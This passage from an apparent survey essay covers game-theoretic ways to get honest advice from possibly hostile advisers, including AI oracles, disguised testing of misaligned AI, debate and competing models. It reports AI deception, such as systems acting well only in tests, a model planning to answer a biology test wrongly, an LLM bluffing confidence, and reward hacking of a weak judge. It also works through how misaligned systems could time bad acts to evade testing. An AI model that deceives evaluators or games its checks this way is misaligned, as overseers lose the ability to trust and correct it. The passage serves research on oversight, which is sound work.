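| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| A 5%, B 10% | B | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| A 90%, B 10% | A | −0.33 | 0.27 |

The bonus doesn't make the adviser honest about B, because the adviser expects the same pay for any figure it reports below 60%. This often doesn't matter, since the advisee still takes the right action and knows its chance of success. Chen and Kash confirm that no rule can do better for an advisee who always takes the action that looks best.

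An advisee can also make honesty about every action the adviser's only best strategy by giving every action some chance of being tried. In the version that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the advisee usually takes the action that looks best, sometimes takes another, and divides the adviser's score by the probability it gave to the action it took. Suppose the advisee takes A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time. The adviser's score on B is then multiplied by 20 but counts in only one round out of 20 on average. The adviser therefore expects the same score as if the advisee tried both actions every time, and gains nothing by understating how good A is.

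The method lowers the advisee's chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. An adviser who honestly gave B a 10% chance also gets a penalty of 16.2 if B succeeds. The method is unusable when one of the actions is lethal, such as drinking poison.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every rule that works without random choices amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the advisee's project. Each share pays in proportion to how well the project turns out. Any fixed number of shares gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best action. To get a forecast as well, the advisee can sell shares at a rising price. The adviser buys until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, so its purchases reveal its estimate.

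Othman and Sandholm's rule is a sale of this kind. An adviser who reports *q* in effect buys 2*q* shares for a total of *q*², and each share pays 1 if the action succeeds. With action A, the adviser buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and expects to get 0.72 back.

The adviser's purchases reveal only the project's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper rule of this type can also give the adviser a strict incentive to be honest about anything else, such as the probability of one particular outcome. A reward for accuracy about such details would again make the adviser favour actions whose details are easy to predict. An advisee who fears a rare disaster must therefore make the value of the shares depend on it, instead of paying separately for a forecast.

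*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists other remedies, including scoring the adviser on a substitute outcome that the decision doesn't affect and making several advisers compete for a fixed total score.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts even when the advisee isn't choosing between actions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to an oracle's profit forecasts. A company makes its baseline profit if nobody sees the forecast, but 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast if the oracle publishes it.

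If a company has a baseline of 6 and the oracle publishes a forecast of 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. If the oracle publishes 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecast is correct. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore do best to publish 10.5. That seems harmless here, but the same reward would encourage an oracle to predict a bank run that the prediction itself sets off.

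Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which works like this:

1. The oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, a mechanism erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automatic system keeps a record, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.

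The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. For the company above, that forecast is 6. In the simulation, a small neural network learned only from cases in which its answer was erased, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error in the published cases stayed above zero because publishing a forecast equal to the baseline raises profits by 30%.

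Being wrong in this way is useful when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would be penalized for a warning that worked, but a counterfactual oracle would not. The same paper proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

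One weakness of the design is that the oracle describes a world in which the advisee never saw its advice, but advisees often want to know what will happen if they follow it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors also try the treatment when the oracle's answer is erased.

People whose answer is erased will also be tempted to ask again. If they ask a second oracle, the first may anticipate this and forecast a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. One could instead have the oracle assume that all later answers will be erased too, but it would then forecast the behaviour of someone who keeps asking and never gets a reply.

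The design's most serious limitation is its assumption that the oracle cares only about the reward it gets before it shuts down. It also assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer. The design removes a reason to manipulate people that an ordinary reward for accuracy would create, but an oracle that already wanted something from its readers could still use the published answers to manipulate them.

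#### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for answers that people read, but it can only pick from a short list that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For example, the oracle might name one company from a list and get a reward between 0 and 1, with 1 if that company's shares do best over the next week and 0 if they do worst. The list prevents it from composing a message that would persuade people to release it.

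This oracle can also answer questions that have no obvious right answer. For example, a funder looking for the most promising research project could pay for the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did.

Self-fulfilling answers become a problem again, since naming a company may raise its share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Because parts that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles unless the designers can check and reward each part before asking for the next.

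Limiting an adviser to a short list of answers protects people from persuasive messages, but a bad choice from the list can still hurt them. The hostile adviser in the medicine example had only two possible messages and still kept the patient from the cure. The low-bandwidth oracle is useful because the designers control its reward and the list keeps it from getting a better reward elsewhere.

### Advisers who worry about their reputation

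Human advisers usually have their own aims, and even harmless aims can distort advice. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) studies an adviser who shares the organisation's goals but also wants to look competent. The adviser privately judges how likely a project is to succeed, then recommends either the project or a safe alternative. The organisation has committed to follow the recommendation. Outsiders see whether a recommended project succeeds but never learn how a rejected one would have done.

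In this model, success improves the adviser's reputation, failure damages it, and a safe recommendation leaves it unchanged. Averaged over all recommended projects, the gains and losses cancel out. But the adviser who is least confident in a recommended project fails more often than average, so they expect to lose reputation by recommending it. Advisers therefore reject some projects that the organisation would want.

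Lukyanov and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract for correcting this pays only after failure. Suppose advisers' confidence in their projects is spread evenly between 20% and 80%, and the organisation wants to pursue every project with at least a 50% chance of success. An adviser who is 50% confident needs extra pay worth 10 on average to recommend the project. Paying 20 after success would provide that, and so would paying 20 after failure. But the advisers who recommend projects are 65% confident on average, so the success bonus costs the organisation 13 per recommendation and the failure payment only 7. Most of the success bonus goes to confident advisers who would have recommended their projects anyway.

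The payment must not be so large that the adviser would rather fail. A promise not to dismiss someone over a reasonable project that failed serves the same purpose as cash. If the organisation's rules cap such protection, the cheapest contract uses all of it first and adds a success bonus only to cover any shortfall.

The organisation should never remove the excess caution completely. A project at the 50% margin is worth nothing to it on average, so letting advisers reject projects just above that margin loses it almost nothing and saves on payments. It can also save by reviewing recommendations internally and keeping vetoes confidential. Outsiders then can't tell a veto from safe advice, so the adviser has less to fear and needs less pay.

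Giving this adviser more shares in the project would not correct the adviser's caution. A share in a borderline project is worth nothing on average, so any worry about reputation is enough to tip the adviser towards the safe option. The payment after failure would backfire with a hostile adviser, because it rewards the outcome that adviser wants. Even with well-meaning advisers, the contract depends on whether they know how able they are. Lukyanov and colleagues assume that they don't, and note that advisers who do know may recommend too many risky projects instead of too few.

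### Advisers with a stake in the decision

Other advisers gain directly from one of the options. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) describes a mayor who must hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, depending on the forecast. The weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall.

Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the reported chance of rain is above 50%, and the forecaster gains $4 if the hall is hired. The forecaster also loses $100 times the squared error of the forecast. If the true chance is 40%, exaggerating it to just over 50% costs the forecaster an extra $1 on average but gains $4. The forecaster will exaggerate whenever the true chance is between 30% and 50%.

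Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule. The mayor sets the pay so that it and the forecaster's gain from the decision add up to a proper scoring rule. Here the mayor can pay $4 extra whenever the ceremony is in the park. The forecaster then no longer cares where it takes place and again does best by reporting honestly.

To do this, the mayor has to know what the forecaster stands to gain. If the mayor believes that the hall is worth only $3 to the forecaster, a $1 incentive to exaggerate remains, and the forecaster does so when the true chance is between 40% and 50%. Boutilier derives limits on how far an expert will misreport when the decision maker is unsure of the expert's interests. The limits are tighter when the penalty for error is steeper, and a steep penalty matters most near the point where the decision changes. With a penalty of $10,000 times the squared error, the same mistake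 by the mayor would lead the forecaster to exaggerate only when the true chance is between 49% and 50%.

### Advisers paid whenever they are used

Sometimes the advisee can't offer a contract, and only concern for its reputation restrains the adviser. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. Before each of two tasks, the agent learns whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. The user then delegates the task or does it herself. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

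Suppose someone values a finished task at 10, would spend effort worth 5 doing it herself, and would pay an agent a fee of 2. She should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. An agent with a 40% chance should say so and go without the fee.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so the agent could claim high confidence and collect the fee without risking its reputation. So when the user delegates only after a confident report, a dishonest agent always bluffs if its reputation would survive a failure. If one failure would end her trust, an agent with a 40% chance of success gains this fee by bluffing but has a 60% chance of losing the next one. It still always bluffs unless the next fee matters to it at least 1.67 times as much as this one.

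An agent may also understate its confidence, but only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be dishonest than honest. She then treats a low report as a better sign than a high one.

Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the agent's role and told it the true chance that it would succeed on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. Where the theory predicts that an agent would always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. When the user was certain to delegate, the model estimated the chance at 68% on average.

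The model behaved similarly on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% but got 73% of the answers right. The game's incentives widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. They also made the reports less informative, as the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

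The researchers calculate that a user who trusted the model's reports in the simpler game would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model reports, she could recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the other 71% because the reports lack the information she needs.

The user in Arghal and colleagues' setup cannot impose a penalty, but suppose the agent had to pay a fine to a third party after every failure. With the figures above, a fine of about 6.67 in a single round would make the agent want the task only when its chance of success was above 70%, which is also the user's threshold. The fine has to be more than three times the fee because a task at that threshold fails only 30% of the time.

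### Tests that look like real use

A hostile adviser may not want money or any other reward the designer can offer, but it needs someone to use its advice. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, base a test on that need. The designer tests an AI system before deciding whether to deploy it. A friendly system wants to act well, while a misaligned one wants to act badly in real use and would rather not be deployed than act well there.

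If the system knows when it is being tested, both types behave well in the tests, so the results can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the tests look exactly like real use and that the system remembers none of its earlier tasks. Developers can prevent an AI system from remembering earlier tasks by resetting it or running separate copies. The system then has to behave the same way, or with the same probabilities, in tests and in real use.

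Suppose a misaligned system gains 9 by acting badly once deployed, loses 1 by acting well, and gets nothing if the designer rejects it. The designer deploys only systems that pass all *N* tests. If the system acts well with probability *γ* each time, its expected payoff is *γ*ᴺ(9 − 10*γ*), which is highest when *γ* is 0.9 × *N*/(*N* + 1).

| Number of tests | Misaligned system acts well | Misaligned system passes every test |
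|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% of the time | 45% |
| 9 | 81% | 15% |
| 99 | 89% | About 0.001% |

More tests make a misaligned system behave better, which Chen and colleagues call disciplining, and make it less likely to be deployed, which they call screening.

The designer may prefer disciplining a misaligned system to screening it out. Suppose the designer commits to deploying any system that acts well in at least 88% of a long series of tests. A misaligned system will then act well slightly more often than that, because it still benefits from deployment if the required rate is below 90%. If the designer gains as much from a good act as it loses from a bad one, this system is worth deploying. But if a bad act does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, the designer needs good behaviour more than 95% of the time. No misaligned system with these payoffs would meet that requirement, so the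 designer should try to screen it out.

Full discipline requires the designer to commit in advance. Otherwise, a threat to reject a system that acted well 60% of the time is not credible, because the designer would still gain by deploying it. Screening needs no such commitment as long as the system can't remember its past tests. Chen and colleagues also consider systems with perfect memory. The designer can vary the number of tests at random so that such a system can't be sure when testing has ended. This works only with a commitment, because the designer sometimes has to deploy a system it has good reason to distrust.

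#### What a perfect record is worth

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to an AI coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests and then uses the assistant 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and would like to write insecure code.

If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the odds that an assistant was misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that chooses its rate with the tests in mind would write insecure code only about once in 1,000 times. It would then pass all the tests about 37% of the time and write insecure code about 10 times afterwards. By Bayes' rule, an assistant with a perfect record still has about a 27% chance of being misaligned.

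The tests nevertheless prevent most of the harm. Without them, a misaligned assistant could write insecure code all 10,000 times.

Ten bad acts are tolerable only if none is catastrophic. If the assistant instead needs just one success and gains nothing from more, then with the same numbers of tests and uses it does best to act badly about once in 4,200 tasks. It then has about a 72% chance of passing the tests and achieving its aim. The company could reduce this chance to 25% by running as many tests as there will be real uses, and to about 3.5% by running ten times as many tests as uses. The number of tests needed therefore depends on what a misaligned assistant wants, which the company doesn't know.

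These calculations also assume that the company recognises every bad act. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an assistant would prefer harm that the tests can't reveal, so a test deters only the kinds of harm the tester can notice.

#### If the adviser can recognise a test

Tests deter manipulative advice only if the adviser cannot tell them from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the tests and temporarily reduced emissions. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, state that an AI system being tested must be unable to tell a simulation from the real world and must forget whether it has been in a simulation before. Their own contribution is a set of 61 decision problems involving forgetfulness, some of them about testing, and faster algorithms for finding good strategies in them. A tester could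 use such algorithms to estimate how a strategic system would respond to a planned series of tests.

Chen and colleagues show that enough tests can screen out misaligned systems even when those systems get noisy hints about whether a task is real. Kovařík and colleagues add, however, that if a system will sometimes have conclusive evidence that a task is real, extra tests may not make the designer any more likely to catch it.

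In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues called AI models' scores on benchmarks of such awareness not particularly impressive, but expected them to rise. They also reported that released language models had sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 planned to give some wrong answers on a biology test, but answered correctly after concluding that the test was probably about its ethics.

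Tests may still work in such cases, because a model that suspects a test just as often in real use can't use that suspicion to behave differently there. The incentive disappears only if the model is suspicious more often in tests than in real use, so developers need to measure both rates. But if models' suspicions become more accurate, disguised tests would weaken just as models become capable enough to make them necessary.

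Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach, which limits the information an AI receives, as complementary to these tests. In their hospital example, the hospital limits how many patients a hostile AI can harm, even if the AI knows that the patients are real.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Suppose that misleading the advisee is worth *M* to an adviser, and that the advisee catches the manipulation with probability *d*. If caught, the adviser loses *P*. The penalty deters the adviser only if *dP* is greater than *M*. For example, if the manipulation is worth 1,000 and the advisee catches it one time in four, the penalty has to be more than 4,000, so an adviser with less than that to lose will still manipulate.

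Rewards such as shares and compensation rules have a similar limit, and are best suited to advisers whose interests differ only moderately from the advisee's. An adviser that loses 0.20 for every 1 the advisee gains will give good advice if it receives more than a fifth of the gain. An adviser that loses 1 for every 1 the advisee gains would need more than the whole gain, which would leave the advisee worse off than without the advice.

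Dismissal is often the only penalty available, and a purely hostile adviser that is dismissed loses only the chance to do harm later. If the adviser can do more harm through one decision than through all the later ones together, the threat of dismissal won't deter it, even if the advisee is certain to discover the manipulation.

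## Does it help to consult several advisers?

An advisee who can't check or reward advice may still be able to ask someone else. If two advisers name different doors in the game with one prize, at least one is wrong. If they are also rivals, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The advisee loses both benefits if the advisers agree on a lie.

Suppose there are ten doors, each adviser is friendly with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and hostile advisers agree in advance on a wrong door. Two advisers are both friendly 49% of the time, both hostile 9% of the time, and one of each 42% of the time. When they agree, the door they name holds the prize with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. When they disagree, each named door has a 50% chance. An advisee who has to open a door therefore wins 49% + 21% = 70% of the time, the same as with one adviser. The second adviser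 only shows how risky the choice is, which helps an advisee who can decline or look for more evidence.

A third adviser can break ties. An advisee who follows the majority wins whenever at least two of the three advisers are friendly, which is 78% of the time. In another 19% of cases, two hostile advisers outvote a friendly one by agreeing on a false answer, and the advisee picks the wrong door. Researchers later tried one honest adviser against two deceptive ones in chess. If the two hostile advisers couldn't coordinate and each named a wrong door at random, they would agree only one time in nine, and the advisee would win about 84% of the time.

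An advisee who knows that exactly two of the three advisers are enemies shouldn't follow the majority. If the enemies always agreed, the advisee could follow the adviser who disagreed with them and pick the right door every time. The enemies do better by naming two different wrong doors. The advisee then hears three different answers and has a one in three chance of picking the right one, the same as with a single adviser who is friendly with probability one third.

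### Experts with known biases

Economists have mostly studied milder conflicts, in which the expert's preferred decision differs from the advisee's in a known direction. For example, a general might always want a somewhat larger defence budget than the minister would choose with the same information.

In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) consider a decision maker who consults two better-informed but biased experts in turn. They prove that the decision maker never learns the whole truth in equilibrium. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both never helps. For example, a general and an arms manufacturer both want a larger budget, so neither has much reason to correct the other's exaggerations. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals may bring out the whole truth.

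Getting the truth from advisers can be easier when the decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that two experts can then typically reveal everything, however large their conflict with the decision maker. Suppose a city has to set its spending on roads and parks, and the right amounts are 40 and 20. A road engineer wants 15 more for roads, and a parks director wants 15 more for parks. Both know the right amounts, and each suffers a loss equal to the squared distance between the city's spending and their own ideal. The city should ask the engineer about parks and the director about roads. The engineer agrees with the city about parks and can't influence the roads figure, so the engineer does best by answering honestly. The same reasoning applies to the director, with roads and parks swapped.

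A working version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives a sufficient condition for this: the experts have squared losses like these, report simultaneously, and have linearly independent ideal points, meaning that their biases do not lie along the same line. If the engineer and the director both wanted more for roads, the city could trust them about parks but not about roads.

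The experts also have to act separately. If the engineer and the director could make a binding deal to overstate each other's figure by 7.5, each would cut their loss from 225 to 112.5 and leave the city worse off. The method can therefore fail if the experts collude, even though it works when their biases are large.

Later work relaxed some of the other assumptions. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Robust Almost Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multi-Sender Cheap Talk*, show that experts who make small errors can still reveal almost everything if the range of possible states is large enough. Nafziger and colleagues (2019) let the decision maker be unsure of both the direction and the size of the experts' biases. Whether the experts can reveal the whole truth then depends on how the range of possible biases relates to the limits on the decision maker's actions. When they can, there is also an equilibrium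 in which the decision maker punishes small deviations from the truth only slightly.

### How a second adviser can make the first less honest

Adding an adviser can also reduce what the others reveal. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who has to estimate a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The leader and each adviser privately see their own yes-or-no signal, which is "yes" with probability equal to the number. An adviser's bias is how much higher (or lower) than the truth they want the leader's estimate to be.

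Suppose an adviser with a bias of 0.11 sees a "no". If the leader's only other signal is her own, reporting "yes" instead of "no" would raise her estimate by 0.25. On average, the honest report leaves her estimate 0.11 below what the adviser wants, and the lie would put it 0.14 above, so the adviser is honest. If the leader also hears from a second adviser who is honest and equally well informed, each report matters less, and the lie raises her estimate by only 0.20. That puts it 0.09 above what the first adviser wants, which is closer than 0.11 below, so the first adviser lies.

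In general, an adviser is honest only if their bias is at most half the distance that a lie would move the leader's estimate. The largest bias that allows honesty is 1/8 for a single adviser and 1/10 for each of two equally informed advisers. A second adviser helps if both stay honest, because the leader's average squared error then falls from 1/24 to 1/30.

Migrow and colleagues study a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed adviser with a larger bias, or both. If consultation is little burden and both biases are small, she should consult both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, she should first drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one honest. If the bias grows further, the better-informed adviser would lie even when consulted alone, so she should consult only the loyal one.

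A leader who isn't sure how biased her better-informed adviser is may add the loyal adviser after learning that the better-informed one is more likely to share her aims. Migrow and colleagues also conjecture that advisers who compete for reputation would behave differently, because the leader could keep them honest by cross-checking their reports.

### Competition among misaligned advisers

Even if every adviser has the wrong aims, their aims may balance out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user of several misaligned AI models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. Their main condition is that the user's interests are close to a weighted mixture of the advisers' interests. In mathematical terms, the user's payoff function lies near the convex hull of the advisers' payoff functions. There must be weights *w*, none negative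 and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every state of the world. Here *u* is the user's payoff, each *U* is an adviser's payoff, all payoffs run from 0 to 1, and *ε* measures how far the best mixture is from the user's interests.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers each favour a sponsor's drugs. Suppose three companies make one drug each, and each company's model has the doctor's utility function plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. In an equal mixture of the three utility functions, the bonus is 0.1 whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so it doesn't affect which drug is best. *ε* is therefore zero even though all three models are biased.

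In the game, each AI provider first commits to a conversation rule, meaning how its model will respond at every point in a conversation. The user knows these rules when she uses the models. There are three main theorems, each of which covers every equilibrium among the providers:

- Suppose the user talks to all the models, and a perfectly aligned one could have led her to her best action. Her payoff is then at most 2*ε* below what the aligned model would have given her.
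- Suppose instead that she simply reports her honest expectations in each round, and tends to choose better actions without always choosing the best. An aligned model then only has to be able to teach her roughly what each action is worth. She still gets close to the best possible payoff, with further losses for her estimation errors and imperfect choices.
- Suppose she evaluates all the models and then uses only the best one. The 2*ε* guarantee then holds without any assumption about what an aligned model could have taught her.

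The proof is short when the user picks one model. Any provider could switch to the conversation rule of a perfectly aligned model, and the user would pick that provider if she were doing worse than the rule would allow. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching, so the weighted average of the providers' payoffs can't be higher under the aligned rule than it already is. That average is within *ε* of the user's payoff in both situations, so she can be at most 2*ε* worse off than with the aligned model.

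The mixture condition always holds if one adviser is a true friend, since the mixture can put all its weight on that adviser. Yet the advisee with one friend and two enemies found the prize only a third of the time. An advisee in an oracle game can't tell which adviser is the friend, whereas Collina and colleagues' user can, because she knows how each model will behave before she relies on it. An evaluation period could give the user that knowledge, but only if the models behave the same way afterwards. Collina and colleagues note that cheap-talk models, in which advisers don't commit to how they will behave, may become more relevant as AI agents change over time.

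#### Testing the mixture condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a person's judgments than any single model. In one test, a language model with a common-sense prompt played the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios. The advisers were 100 versions of the model with reworded prompts. The best mixture's squared error was about 52% lower than the best single adviser's. In a similar test against average human film ratings, it was about 71% lower. Mixtures of nine language models also came closer to the answers of individual respondents in American opinion surveys.

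Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small versions of the game in which the user picks one model, with three to five states and up to six advisers. The user's payoff was never below the theoretical guarantee and was usually above it. Adding a second adviser raised the payoff significantly in most cases.

These experiments support the mixture condition better than they support the prediction about behaviour. The advisers in the small games were payoff tables with computed strategies, so no language model had to work out how to compete for a user.

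### When all the advisers err in the same direction

If all the advisers share a bias, every mixture of them has it too, however many there are. Suppose the three medical models all add 0.3 for the same company's drug. The best choice of the constant *c* still leaves *ε* at 0.15, so the guarantee only limits the user's loss to 0.3. With this bias, the models can steer her to the favoured drug whenever it is less than 0.3 worse than the best one.

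More advisers help if their errors are independent. Collina and colleagues consider models whose aims are right on average but vary at random, and calculate how many are enough for a simple average to be close to the user's interests. With ten actions, ten states and a 95% chance of success, their formula gives about 415 models for an *ε* of 0.1.

Real models' errors may not be independent. In the film test, a simple average of the 100 advisers did worse than the best single one, which is hard to explain if their errors were random and cancelled out. The successful mixtures used weights that Collina and colleagues needed the human ratings to find. The competing providers don't need to know these weights, but a user who simply averages their advice can't expect the same benefit.

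### Debate

The idea of using one AI adviser to check another goes back to AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The hope, as quoted by Collina and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose two advisers give different totals for a list of a million numbers, which is too long for the judge to add up. The judge asks each for the totals of the first and second halves. Their answers must differ for at least one half, so the judge splits that half again. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to see who was wrong. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates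 like this can in theory settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

The method depends on the advisers disagreeing. If both gave the same false total, the judge would have nothing to follow up. Rewarding only the winner gives each adviser a reason to challenge the other's false total, unless both want the judge to fail more than they want to win the debate.

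Recent experiments suggest that debate can help a weaker judge, but not reliably. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so it corrected some mistaken beliefs but left the judges only 7.6 percentage points better than chance. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

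Combining several judges' votes worked better. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Language models were less consistent as judges. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief about the topic, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of AI judges also had trouble with shared errors. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer less often than a wrong one (11.1% against 27.8%).

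Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the proposer. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, neither was true and debate made no difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit, although rebuttal allowed full revelation in Krishna and Morgan's model.

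Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for judging individual answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems and rewarding it when a weaker model judged its solution correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with the correct answers.

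In early trials, however, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think that without such limits, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge.

### Competing for a client

The long-winded critic was competing to win rather than to be right. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) study two advisers who want only to be chosen. In each round, a client picks one adviser to follow when betting on whether a lottery will come out black or white. Both advisers then see the same evidence about the odds and announce their predictions. The client bets as the chosen adviser recommends, sees the result, and decides whom to pick next.

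In one model, the client gives each adviser a weight and picks the adviser with the higher weight. When the advisers' predictions differ, the client multiplies each adviser's weight by the square of the probability that adviser gave to the actual result, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8, the ignored one has 0.2, and black has a 55% chance of coming up. The favoured adviser gives black a probability of 5/9, which is close to the truth. If the ignored adviser says the same, the weights don't change and the client stays with the favourite. If the ignored adviser instead says that white is certain, and white comes up, which has a 45% chance, the favourite's weight falls to about 0.44 and the client switches. An adviser who cares only about being chosen in the next round therefore does better by lying when ignored, while the favourite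 does best by staying close to the evidence.

Kurvers and colleagues tested this strategy on 802 people in a pilot study and six experiments. Participants chose between two programmed advisers over 20 rounds. One was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when it was ignored and had weak evidence, it contradicted that evidence with medium confidence. In all seven studies, participants became more likely to choose the strategic adviser as the rounds went on, although in one study the effect was not statistically significant. Groups that voted and pairs that discussed their choice also came to favour the strategic adviser.

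The advantage was largest when the evidence was weakest and mostly disappeared when it was strong. Participants were especially likely to switch after losing a bet if the adviser they had ignored had recommended the other colour. They noticed that they would have won with that adviser, without recognising that this was mostly luck. The result counts against Migrow and colleagues' conjecture that competition for reputation keeps advisers honest, at least when clients judge advisers by one uncertain result at a time. People who played the advisers in earlier experiments used a milder version of the strategy, exaggerating their confidence when ignored instead of contradicting the evidence.

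If the client paid each adviser according to the squared error of their own prediction, neither would have a reason to call white certain. In the lottery above, the honest adviser would expect a penalty of about 0.25, and the one who called white certain would expect 0.55. But the second adviser still has a 45% chance of looking better in any single round, so rewarding only whoever looked better last time encourages an adviser who is behind to gamble.

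The clients in Kurvers and colleagues' study lost nothing on average by switching, because the strategic adviser told the truth whenever they followed it. A hostile adviser could gain a client's trust in the same way and then use it to do harm.

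## What happens when people and language models play these games?

The theory describes players who work out what a hostile adviser would do and choose the best response, but real players often don't. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a version of Sobel's theory of credibility, in which a hostile adviser can build trust by telling the truth and then exploit that trust with one damaging lie. They kept adding sessions until 2019, reaching a total of 417 participants, mostly students in Paris.

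An adviser and an advisee play 20 rounds together. Each round runs as follows.

1. A computer picks 0 or 1 with equal probability and shows the number only to the adviser.
2. The adviser tells the advisee which number it is, truthfully or not.
3. The advisee picks any number from 0 to 1 and loses the squared distance between that pick and the truth.
4. The advisee finds out whether the adviser told the truth.

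The fifth of the 20 rounds counts five times as much as any other. One adviser in five is a computer program that always tells the truth. The rest are people who earn whatever the advisee loses. They have to lie in about half of the rounds but can choose which ones. In the main version, advisees know how common the truthful programs are and that human advisers lie half the time on average, but nobody tells them what the human advisers want.

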